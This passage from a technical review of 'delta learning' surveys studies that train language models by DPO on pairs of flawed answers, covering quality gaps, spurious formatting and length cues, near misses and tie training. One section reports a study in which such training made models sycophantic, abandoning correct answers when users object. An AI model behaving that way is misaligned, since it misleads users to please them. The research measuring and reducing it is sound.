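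The model went far beyond anything in its training data, as the hypothesis predicts, but the pairs contained no information about where to stop. A developer who wanted four headings per answer would have been no better off with 81 than with 3. Overshooting is less of a worry for qualities such as accuracy, where more is always better, than for qualities such as detail or caution, where the best amount is somewhere in the middle.

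### A model's own answers over a weaker model's

Geng and colleagues then tested general quality. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and used its answers as the chosen ones. The rejected answers came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained the larger model on these pairs, so the chosen answers were no better than those it already produced.

DPO raised the model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with small gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. Training the model to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. The average also fell, to 63.2, when the team reversed the pairs so that the model learned to prefer the weaker model's answers.

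The smaller model must have written the better answer to some prompts, so some labels were wrong. The order was reliable only on average, and this was enough. But the effect is small and is much weaker evidence than the headings.

### Matching a recipe that used stronger models

The largest experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models. For its preference stage, the Tülu 3 team collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of models. The pool contained 22 models, according to Geng and Lambert (2026) in *Research in the Wild*. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen answer.

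Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, and nobody judged the answers. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks.

| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average of the trained model |
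|---|---|---|
| No preference fine-tuning | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of the lower-compute datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). Writing the answers took about 6 percent as much computation.

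The saving is impressive, but it is less clear that the model learned from answers worse than its own. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had about the same average score as the model being trained, but their scores on individual benchmarks were very different. On MATH, for example, Qwen scored 63.1 and the model being trained scored 31.2. About 85 percent of the total gain came from benchmarks on which Qwen was already ahead, so much of the improvement could be ordinary learning from a stronger model.

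The Llama pairs are a cleaner case. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model in training scored 76.0 percent, the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 75.7, and the model that wrote the rejected answers scored 44.4. Geng and Lambert report that training on the chosen answers alone lowered the score to 70.3 and training on the rejected answers alone lowered it to 46.4, but training the model to prefer the chosen answers to the rejected ones raised it to 81.5. Neither of the models that wrote the answers could have taught it to score that high by example.

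None of these pairs were near misses in Winston's sense, because the two answers came from different models and could differ in method, wording and layout as well as in their mistakes. DPO makes small changes to the model over hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the effects of a difference tend to cancel out if it favours the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. The effects of a consistent difference, such as a larger model's tendency to write more, don't cancel.

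### How large the gap should be

To vary the quality gap, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs fitted the same pattern.

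The quality of the chosen answers mattered less with DPO than with imitation. With imitation, the model improved only if a stronger model had written the answers, and the gains grew with that model's strength. With DPO, better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and further improvement made little difference. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model brought a smaller gain than their quality gap would suggest, probably because they were so much worse than what the trained model could write.

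Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probability of both answers fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

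A small gap in quality is different from a small difference in text. Equally good answers from two strong models may have hardly a sentence in common, and a near miss with a wrong result may match the correct solution nearly word for word. The 21 datasets varied the quality of the answers but did not control how closely their texts matched, so they show little about how close the texts should be or whether to avoid near misses.

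### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works for a much simpler learner, logistic regression. Each question is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space, and the answer is yes or no. A model is an arrow from the origin of that space, and it answers yes to every question on the side the arrow points towards. A "true" arrow determines the right answers, and a model's alignment is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the true one. An alignment of 1 means the model is always right, and 0 means it does no better than a coin toss.

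There are three models: a student and two teachers. The teachers answer each question, and training makes the student prefer the better teacher's answer. If the teachers agree, the student doesn't change. Averaged over all questions, training moves the student's arrow in the direction of

(chosen teacher's arrow) − (rejected teacher's arrow),

where both arrows have length 1. The part of each teacher's arrow that points towards the truth is equal to its alignment. Since the chosen teacher has the higher alignment, the difference always points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are.

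The rest of each arrow is error, and errors can spoil the result. Let s, c and r be the alignments of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. The student starts to improve if

(c − r)(1 − s²) − s × E > 0.

The first term is the useful signal. E is the dot product of the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors (the chosen teacher's minus the rejected teacher's). It measures how far that difference points in the same direction as the student's error. For an arrow with alignment a, the error has length √(1 − a²).

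Suppose the student has an alignment of 0.8, the chosen teacher 0.5 and the rejected teacher 0.3. The student answers 79.5 percent of questions correctly, well above the chosen teacher's 66.7 percent and the rejected teacher's 59.7 percent. The useful signal is (0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072. The errors of the student, chosen teacher and rejected teacher have lengths 0.6, 0.866 and 0.954.

If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, E is 0 and the condition comes to 0.072, so the student improves.

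Suppose the chosen teacher's error points in the same direction as the student's, and the rejected teacher's error is unrelated to the student's. Then E is 0.6 × 0.866 = 0.520, and the condition comes to 0.072 − 0.8 × 0.520 = −0.344. The student gets worse even though the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one and the labels are right on average.

If only the rejected teacher shares the student's error instead, E is −0.6 × 0.954 = −0.572. The condition's value is then 0.072 + 0.8 × 0.572 = 0.530, more than seven times its value when the errors are unrelated.

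The condition shows only whether the student begins to improve. If we assume unlimited data and a developer who stops training at the right moment, we can also follow the student's arrow to find the highest accuracy it reaches.

| Who shares the student's error | Condition | Student's best accuracy, starting from 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither teacher | 0.072 | 79.6% |
| Chosen teacher only | −0.344 | 79.5% (no gain) |
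| Rejected teacher only | 0.530 | 86.2% |
| Both, the rejected teacher more | 0.114 | 100% |

With unrelated errors, the student gains only a tenth of a percentage point, because it learns the teachers' errors along with the useful signal. If training continued indefinitely, its accuracy would fall to about 55 percent. In the last row, an extreme case, all three models err in exactly the same direction. The teachers' arrows are then almost the same, so subtracting one from the other leaves little except the direction from worse to better.

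Geng and colleagues emphasize that unrelated errors are normal in their setting. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with accuracies of 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of random teacher pairs satisfy the condition once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. But the errors of real language models are not random, because developers train them on much of the same text and often on each other's answers. The calculation also suggests that unrelated errors permit only tiny gains, so the theorem doesn't explain improvements of several points.

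Another limit of the theorem, which matters for frontier tasks, is that it doesn't cover pairs of wrong answers. It shows that a student can learn from two flawed teachers, but it allows only two possible answers, so when the teachers disagree, one of them must be right. Every pair that changes the student therefore has one right answer and one wrong one, although in the example with unrelated errors the right answer is the chosen one only 58 percent of the time.

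### Errors that the answers share

In general, training on pairs of flawed answers reduces the student's error if the rejected answers contain more of it than the chosen ones, and strengthens it if they contain less. If both contain the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction, and no number of pairs will reveal it. The two earlier algebra solutions had this problem of shared error because both expanded the bracket wrongly.

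A developer should therefore look for rejected answers that contain the model's typical mistakes and chosen answers that don't. A chosen answer can be bad in other ways and still be useful. But it does harm, even if it is better overall, when it contains one of those mistakes and the rejected answer doesn't.

The same condition helps to explain the experiment in which a model preferred its own answers to its sibling's. The student was also the chosen teacher, and moving towards its own arrow can't change its direction, so any improvement had to come from moving away from the weaker model. If the student is at 0.8, the rejected teacher is at 0.3, and their errors are unrelated, the condition comes to −0.108 and training would make the student worse. The student improves only if the cosine between the two models' arrows is above 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The weaker model must therefore make many of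 the same mistakes as the student, to a greater degree. A smaller model from the same family is a natural candidate.

On a frontier task, every available model might treat the same false lemma as true. Training on pairs of their proofs could still teach a model to calculate more carefully, but it would not correct this error. If the models that wrote the chosen proofs used the lemma more often, perhaps because they were better at finding a use for it, training would reinforce the error. Average proof quality could still improve, so a developer who looked only at the average might not notice.

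### Does the order of the answers matter?

In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis on models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions by s1-7B to solutions by the smaller s1-3B. Nemotron-8B was much stronger than either, solving 61 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 18.5 percent for s1-7B. Training it to imitate s1-7B made it worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on pairs of checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. This is a cleaner test than the Tülu experiment because s1-7B scored lower than Nemotron-8B on every mathematics test except GSM8K.

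Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the writer of the rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Scores hardly changed in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but kept rising in science and programming. The researchers attribute the rise to the growing quality gap between chosen and rejected solutions, but the chosen solutions were also getting better in absolute terms, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

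Their most surprising result came from pairs of answers from a single model. Nemotron-4B attempted 3,500 problems several times, and the team sorted its solutions into right and wrong to make four datasets covering the same problems. Without training on these datasets, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1 percent in mathematics.

| Chosen over rejected | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0 | 57.3 |
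| Correct over correct | Between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.7 |
| Incorrect over correct | Between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.6 |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9 | 57.1 |

All four datasets improved the model's performance in mathematics, including the one that taught it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning, not whether the final answer is right.

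That plausibly explains why correctness isn't all that matters, since a solution can contain pages of good reasoning and still end with a mistake. But it doesn't explain the gain from preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. For that, the incorrect solutions would need to contain better reasoning on average than correct ones by the same model, which is hard to believe. More likely, part of the gain has nothing to do with which solutions were preferred. The team used the best checkpoint from each training run before it converged, which by itself could lift all four scores above the untrained model's.

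Geng and colleagues found that their reversed pairs did harm, which conflicts less with the other results than it seems to.

| Study | No training | Better answer chosen | Worse answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 63.9 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.0 | Between 71.9 and 73.0 |

Reversing the order lowered performance by 1.1 points in one study and by at most 1.1 in the other. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, training with the original order was better than no training, but training with the reversed order was worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training helped with either order, and the order affected only how much.

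The reversed control therefore supports the claim that order matters, at least when one model is clearly better than the other. Lee and colleagues' result shows that improvement after preference fine-tuning does not prove that the model learned from the contrast. Comparing results from the two orders is a better test. The headings experiment provides very strong evidence on this test (81.1 against 1.1), but the Tülu experiment would need a reversed version to show how much of its 6.2-point gain depended on order.

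Nor do the pairs of incorrect solutions show that a model can learn from a wrong answer and a less wrong one. The team sorted solutions only by whether the result was right, so the chosen solution in these pairs was not necessarily the better of the two. (Jihan Yao and colleagues came closer by ranking wrong answers according to how wrong they were.)

Lee and colleagues did rank solutions more finely in a separate experiment. A judge model rated 16,500 pairs of solutions by s1-32B and s1-3B on five aspects of reasoning, and the team trained on the pairs with the largest rating gaps. On hard mathematics, the model trained on 5,000 of these pairs scored within 0.65 points of the model trained on all 16,500. The most consistently useful aspect was step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before. DPO often needs only part of a dataset, so a comparison with 5,000 random pairs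 would show how much the selection contributed.

### Combining several weak comparisons

If different pairs of teachers make different errors, combining the pairs might cancel some of the errors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tried this with Qwen3-8B and several pairs of weaker models. They trained a separate adapter for each pair, which is a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's behaviour while leaving its original parameters alone. They then merged the adapters into one. Their merging method, preference delta aggregation with geometric alignment, rotates the components of each adapter to line up with those of a reference adapter before averaging them.

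| Training of Qwen3-8B | Four reasoning tests | Seven search tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair of models | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs in one training run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, simple average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, aligned and averaged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

All the models that wrote answers were weaker than Qwen3-8B, and the best of them averaged 67.2 on the reasoning tests. Each pair of models helped on its own, and the aligned combination helped more. How the adapters are combined clearly matters, because training on all the pairs together did worse than the best single pair. That training should also have averaged out the pairs' errors, so cancelling errors can't be the whole explanation.

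The results on search tasks also show that an average score can hide a large drop in one behaviour. Sun and colleagues had a model classify Qwen3-8B's behaviour on 500 questions that require several searches. After training on answers by the Search-R1 models, Qwen3-8B adapted its searches to what it found in 88.9 percent of cases, up from 23.6, but checked information in only 5.3 percent, down from 57.2. Its average score still rose by three points. Merging the adapter from this training with one that had the opposite strengths raised checking to 61.2 percent.

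Like Geng and colleagues, Sun and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as the better one, and they then checked the labels against the known answers. In only 17.6 to 23.6 percent of pairs did exactly one answer match the known answer. Among these, the label was right for 84.5 to 89.1 percent of the search pairs but only about 66 or 67 percent of the reasoning pairs. A model can evidently learn even when a third of the checkable labels are wrong. Geng and colleagues had found that GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of pairs, and that training with GPT-4o's labels worked no better than training with labels based on model size.

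For the other pairs, which were most of the data, the known answers can't show which answer was better. Sun and colleagues say that both answers in these pairs were usually wrong. This is plausible for search, but the reasoning prompts came from GSM8K, where the models that wrote the answers score between 62 and 84 percent. Unless the matching was very strict, many of the reasoning pairs must have contained two correct answers. The reasoning results are therefore weak evidence about frontier tasks, where correct answers are rare.

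The ZeroSearch models, which were trained to search with another language model imitating a search engine, failed to help. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model's answers to the 3-billion one's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. SSRL, another family trained without a real search engine, failed in a similar way. Sun and colleagues suspect that the larger and smaller models had practised with different simulated search engines and so learned different things, rather than the same thing to different degrees. In the theorem's terms, the difference between them would then have been mostly noise.

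That fits, but the evidence is weak. In the same paper, the merged models' scores on MuSiQue varied by at least 3 points when the team repeated training with different random seeds, so chance could explain a 1.3-point drop. The label check also covered only the model pairs the team later used, so it doesn't show whether the larger ZeroSearch model gave better answers.

### When every answer is good

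Ettinger and colleagues tested delta learning at full scale in the Olmo 3 models. They trained the reasoning models on pairs of answers, one from a large Qwen 3 model and one from a tiny one, because imitation had stopped helping. Further SFT on the larger model's answers lowered a development version's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO also raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 58.8 to 66.3, but made it worse at following precise instructions.

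This confirms that a contrast can help where imitation hurts, but the two answers were not both flawed in the earlier sense, because the larger Qwen model averaged 83.2 on the same tests, well above the model in training. Ettinger and colleagues think imitating its answers hurt because the Olmo model had already learned from better ones. The quality gap between the two Qwen models was also large, since the smaller one averaged only 35.1.

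Their other family, the Instruct models, answers without a long chain of reasoning. For these, the team first tried to improve the preference data from the previous generation, Olmo 2, by using a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers, but the results were no better. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left too little contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so they deliberately made the rejected ones worse.

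| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Adding weak models and rejecting the worst answer raised the average by 2 points, even though the chosen answers were no better. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs did better still, but about 70 percent of the advantage over the Qwen pairs alone came from one of the nine tests, BIG-Bench Hard. Geng and Lambert report that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar design.

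Ettinger and colleagues also applied a version of isolated difference to conversations with several turns. The two conversations in each pair were identical up to the last reply, so differences in earlier replies couldn't affect the comparison.

Training on more pairs eventually lowered some scores. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising when those two began to fall. The theorem also predicts a best stopping point, because the student gradually learns its teachers' errors. The team tuned the number of pairs by picking the checkpoint that did best on known answers, which a developer working on a frontier task would not have.

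## When the answers differ in more than quality

Two models that differ in the quality of their answers usually differ in style too. The stronger one may box its results, use more headings or write longer answers. DPO also trains on these differences. Researchers call a property a spurious feature if it helps predict which answer is chosen but is unrelated to quality.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well such a feature predicts the label when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Let p be the share of chosen answers that have the feature and q the share of rejected answers that have it. Someone who sees only this feature can then guess the label with

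accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p − q|.

Suppose 80 percent of the chosen answers have a boxed result, but only 30 percent of the rejected ones do. We can then guess which answer was chosen without reading any of the mathematics, by picking the one with a box and tossing a coin if both or neither have one. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of pairs, only the chosen answer has a box, so we guess right. In 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent, only the rejected answer has one, so we guess wrong. The coin is right in half of the other 38 percent, so in total we are right 75 percent of the time.

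More pairs from the same two models won't help, because the gap between p and q comes from the models' habits. The gap can also disappear in an average over the whole dataset. If the programming answers had the opposite pattern, with boxes in 30 percent of chosen and 80 percent of rejected answers, an equal mix of the two subjects would have no overall gap. But a student that can tell mathematics from programming could still use the boxes to predict the label correctly 75 percent of the time in each subject.

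When many models write the answers, a model that often uses boxes sometimes writes the rejected one, so the differences in box use between preferred and rejected answers partly cancel out. They don't cancel out if better models generally use more boxes.

### One pair of writers or many

Curci and colleagues tested this with OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference fine-tuning. Training it on its original preference data, in which many models wrote the answers and another model judged them, raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points. The researchers then kept the prompts but had one larger and one smaller model from the same family write all the answers. Across five such pairs, the average change was −0.14 points, and the best pair raised the score by only 0.67 points.

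This comparison both changes the number of writers and removes the judge. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues trained four other models on answers from several writers, still without a judge. The table shows the average change on seven tests.

| Trained model | One pair of writers (average of five pairs) | Mostly the same writers, mixed | Nine writers | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
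| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Mixing the writers helped three of the four models, but by less than half a point. Using nine writers helped three models more, but closed at most two-fifths of the gap with the original data. The nine-writer dataset also used different models as writers, ranked by benchmark score, so the difference in answer quality may have changed too. Diversity seems to help, but most of the original data's advantage must come from something else, perhaps the judge.

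The models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers were easy to tell apart by their formatting. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier used eleven formatting features, such as bold text and boxed results, but not length. Given a random chosen answer and a random rejected one, it scored the chosen one higher 83 percent of the time for a pair of OLMo 2 models, and almost always for another pair.

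In pairs written by some models, length was an even simpler clue to which answer was chosen. Curci and colleagues took the two Qwen 3 models that wrote pairs for Olmo 3 and had them answer the OLMo 2 prompts. The larger model's answer was longer in 81 percent of pairs, typically by about 500 characters, so a student could match most of the labels just by preferring the longer answer. In the original OLMo 2 data, the chosen answer was longer in only 55 percent of pairs.

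During training, the students learned to rank single-pair answers about 27 percent more accurately than the original ones, but they did no better on the tests. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students exploited the writers' habits. A large gap in quality would also make the answers easier to rank, which weakens this evidence, and they didn't remove any of the features to see whether performance recovered. One comparison supports their interpretation. The pair that favored the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model over the 1-billion-parameter one had no bias towards longer chosen answers, and it gave the best average result of the five pairs across the four models in the table. However, it made OLMo2-1B-SFT slightly worse.

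It is harder to explain why delta learning worked so well with the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes. The Qwen pair from Olmo 3 raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by just 0.67 points, so the choice of writers can't be the whole reason. Curci and colleagues did not repeat either experiment, and they used mostly smaller students and different prompts and tests. They also found that single-pair data did severe damage at learning rates that suited the original data, so they tried lower ones. A low learning rate limits the damage but also how much a student can learn, which may partly explain why so many of the changes were close to zero.

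### Sycophancy from neutral answers

A student can also pick up a difference that nobody can find in the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, then raised one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is how often the model then switched to a wrong answer.

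The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model was 12 percent after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. Nearly half of the DPO pairs came from the two Qwen models, and the larger was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Blank and colleagues retrained the model on different parts of the data.

| DPO data | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12% |
| All pairs | 32% |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 35% |
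| Small Qwen model over large one | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same answers with the labels swapped, which is very strong evidence that the direction of the preference caused the change. The judged pairs, which had many writers, produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. Across 15 students with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

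Yet the answers looked harmless. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user made a factual correction, none of which showed sycophantic agreement. A judge model found that 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones agreed with a view in the prompt. By the formula above, using visible agreement to predict that an answer was rejected would be right 50.2 percent of the time. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was chosen in 10.6 percent of cases. A reader of the data would have expected training on it to make the model less sycophantic.

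Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on the DPO loss. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the first model and its probability under the second. That ratio reflects every difference between the two models, including how they would react to an objection. The pairs don't contain such reactions, but the student apparently moves towards the larger Qwen model in general. How answers to unrelated questions carry this information is still unclear.

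There may also be a less worrying explanation. A very small model might keep its answer because the objection has little effect on its output. A student that learned to respond to the user's latest message would then give in more often, but it should also correct more of its real mistakes. Comparing the two increases would show how much of the change is harmful.

Blank and colleagues filtered out 60,000 examples with little effect on sycophancy, although the same method had removed 63 percent of a different unwanted behaviour after discarding 30,000. Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, while six other contrastive losses produced at least as much as DPO. They recommend choosing writers with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice could mean a large pool of writers and a judge. Developers would then have to measure the writers' behaviour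 as well as read their answers.

### When the pairs vary too little

Minimal edits avoid many of these problems because the two answers are nearly identical. But a collection of such pairs can be too uniform. Researchers studying language understanding found this before anyone used DPO, when they had people make small changes to examples so that the correct label changed, a method called counterfactual augmentation.

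*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the second sentence contradicts the first. The edit is an excellent near miss, but it doesn't teach the model to check the number of children. If every editor changes the verb, a model can learn to check only the verb and miss the error in "the three children near the lady are eating something".

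Anything a pair holds constant, such as the word "two", appears with both labels and so looks irrelevant. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that this can do more harm than good. On tests where spurious features no longer predict the label, their model has a larger error with edited data than with ordinary data if the features that editors change account for less than about 77% of the combined strength of all the features that matter.

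They then trained a language model called RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. The table shows its accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Half ordinary, half with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Half ordinary, half with replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

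The model got better at the types of edit it had trained on and worse at the others. Training on a broader category of edits, which replaced whole phrases, generalized better to other edits, as did training on some edits in a second task. When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Huang, Liu and Bowman had also found that edited examples had no advantage over a similar number of new ones (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020).

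Editors can also introduce spurious features. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and the edited data linked negation to contradiction even more strongly than the original data. Training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 55.7 percent on sentences with a negation but no contradiction.

### Why near misses need harmless variations

If every altered example is wrong, a learner can fit all the data with the rule "altered means wrong". Adding near misses with new types of error doesn't contradict this rule, because they are also altered and wrong. To reject the rule, the learner has to see an altered example that is still right.

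*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Other teams had trained CLIP on captions with one wrong detail, such as "blue grass" for a photo of brown grass. One of the resulting models scored "chestnut grass" even lower than "blue grass", although chestnut is a shade of brown. Kamath and colleagues built a test from thousands of images, each with its original caption, a near miss and a harmless variation. The table covers captions in which they replaced a word or phrase.

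| Training | Original beats near miss | Both correct captions beat near miss | Only one correct caption beats near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| An earlier method with near misses (DAC-LLM) | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| New data, near misses only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| New data, harmless variations only | 58.5% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| New data, both | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
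| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The earlier method seems to have gained 26 points, but nearly all of that gain disappears when the model must also accept the harmless variation. The better-controlled comparison, where the data differ only in whether they include harmless variations, shows a small benefit. The model did best on both correct captions when it trained on both kinds of alteration, scoring 2.3 points higher than with near misses alone. That was still far below the 97 percent that people scored.

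The variations also have to be small. One of the earlier methods added whole paraphrases of the captions, and the share of images for which both correct captions ranked above the incorrect one rose only from 44.5 to 45.0 percent. A completely rewritten caption doesn't contradict the rule "altered means wrong", because it doesn't look like the original with one detail changed.

Winston's program also needed correct examples with harmless differences, and it learned from a wedge-topped arch that the shape of the top could vary. A developer who makes near misses by damaging steps in correct solutions should therefore also include correct solutions with harmless changes, such as a renamed variable or two steps in a different order. Otherwise, a student might learn to detect signs of editing instead of errors.

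### Training on ties

A preference pair normally ranks one answer above the other, so it can't show that a difference between them doesn't matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Developers label each tie at random, or include it twice with opposite labels, and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

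For example, one correct solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 might begin by dividing both sides by 3, and another by expanding the bracket. If the ordinary pairs had taught a student to avoid expanding brackets, a tie between these two solutions would counteract that lesson.

Random labels push the student towards indifference because of the shape of the loss. Suppose the student prefers dividing, with a value of 2 for β × margin. The loss is 0.127 if the label matches that preference and 2.127 if it contradicts it, for an average of 1.127. An indifferent student would have a loss of 0.693 with either label. A matching label strengthens the preference with a push of 0.12, while a contradicting label weakens it with a push of 0.88, so the preference shrinks until it reaches zero, where the pushes cancel.

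Moya and colleagues analysed this for a model that scores an answer by adding up weighted features, assuming the score difference between chosen and rejected answers stays small. They proved that ordinary preference training generally gives spurious features some weight if the chosen answers have more of them on average, or if those features occur together with ones that matter. This happens even when every label is correct, and unlimited data from the same source doesn't remove it.

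Ties reduce the weight. Let a be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and let k be how strongly the spurious features vary within ties compared with ordinary pairs (as a ratio of mean squared differences). In the simplest case, where all the spurious features vary equally and independently, the fraction of the weight that remains is at most

a / (a + (1 − a) × k).

If a quarter of the data are ties, at most 75 percent of the weight remains when k is 1, and at most 37.5 percent when k is 5. A few ties with large harmless differences can therefore reduce the weight more than many ties whose answers are nearly the same.

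Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) tested this in a language model in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating affected a hotel's value, while lobby size, building age and similar details only correlated with it. They also report a version in which the tied hotels differed less in the irrelevant details.

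| Training | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties improved accuracy where the correlation had changed and barely reduced it where it hadn't. The students with ties had more training data, but both kinds of tie added the same amount, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds. The model still used the irrelevant details to some extent, because a model that ignored them should do about equally well on all three tests, and this one didn't.

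Ties help most when the student has a strong preference to unlearn. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a student on ordinary pairs and then picked the ties on which it preferred one answer most strongly. In a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 of these ties gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones.

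Thornley and colleagues argue that ties can also reduce the influence of features that developers haven't thought of, as long as the tied answers differ in them. This would be very useful against problems like the hidden sycophancy in the Qwen pairs. A developer could take questions that both Qwen models answer equally well and include each pair of answers with both labels. But the experiments used artificial tasks with known spurious features, so we don't yet know whether this would work.

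An earlier result also gives reason for caution. Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of refusals with randomly chosen labels, which closely resemble ties, and the models began to refuse less often. The hotel experiments tested which option a model preferred, so they would not have revealed a fall in the probability of both answers.

Developers who add ties also need a way to tell that two answers are equally good. A reader's comment on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* points out that even after careful inspection, a developer may know only that two answers look equally good. The reply accepts that ties can't correct a careful judge's mistakes, though they can stop a student from relying on what impresses a hasty judge.

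## Who can say which flawed answer is better on frontier tasks?

To make a tie, a developer has to judge that two answers are equally good. In an ordinary preference pair, the answer marked as better must actually be better, at least on average. An answer key makes that easy to arrange, but frontier tasks often don't have one.

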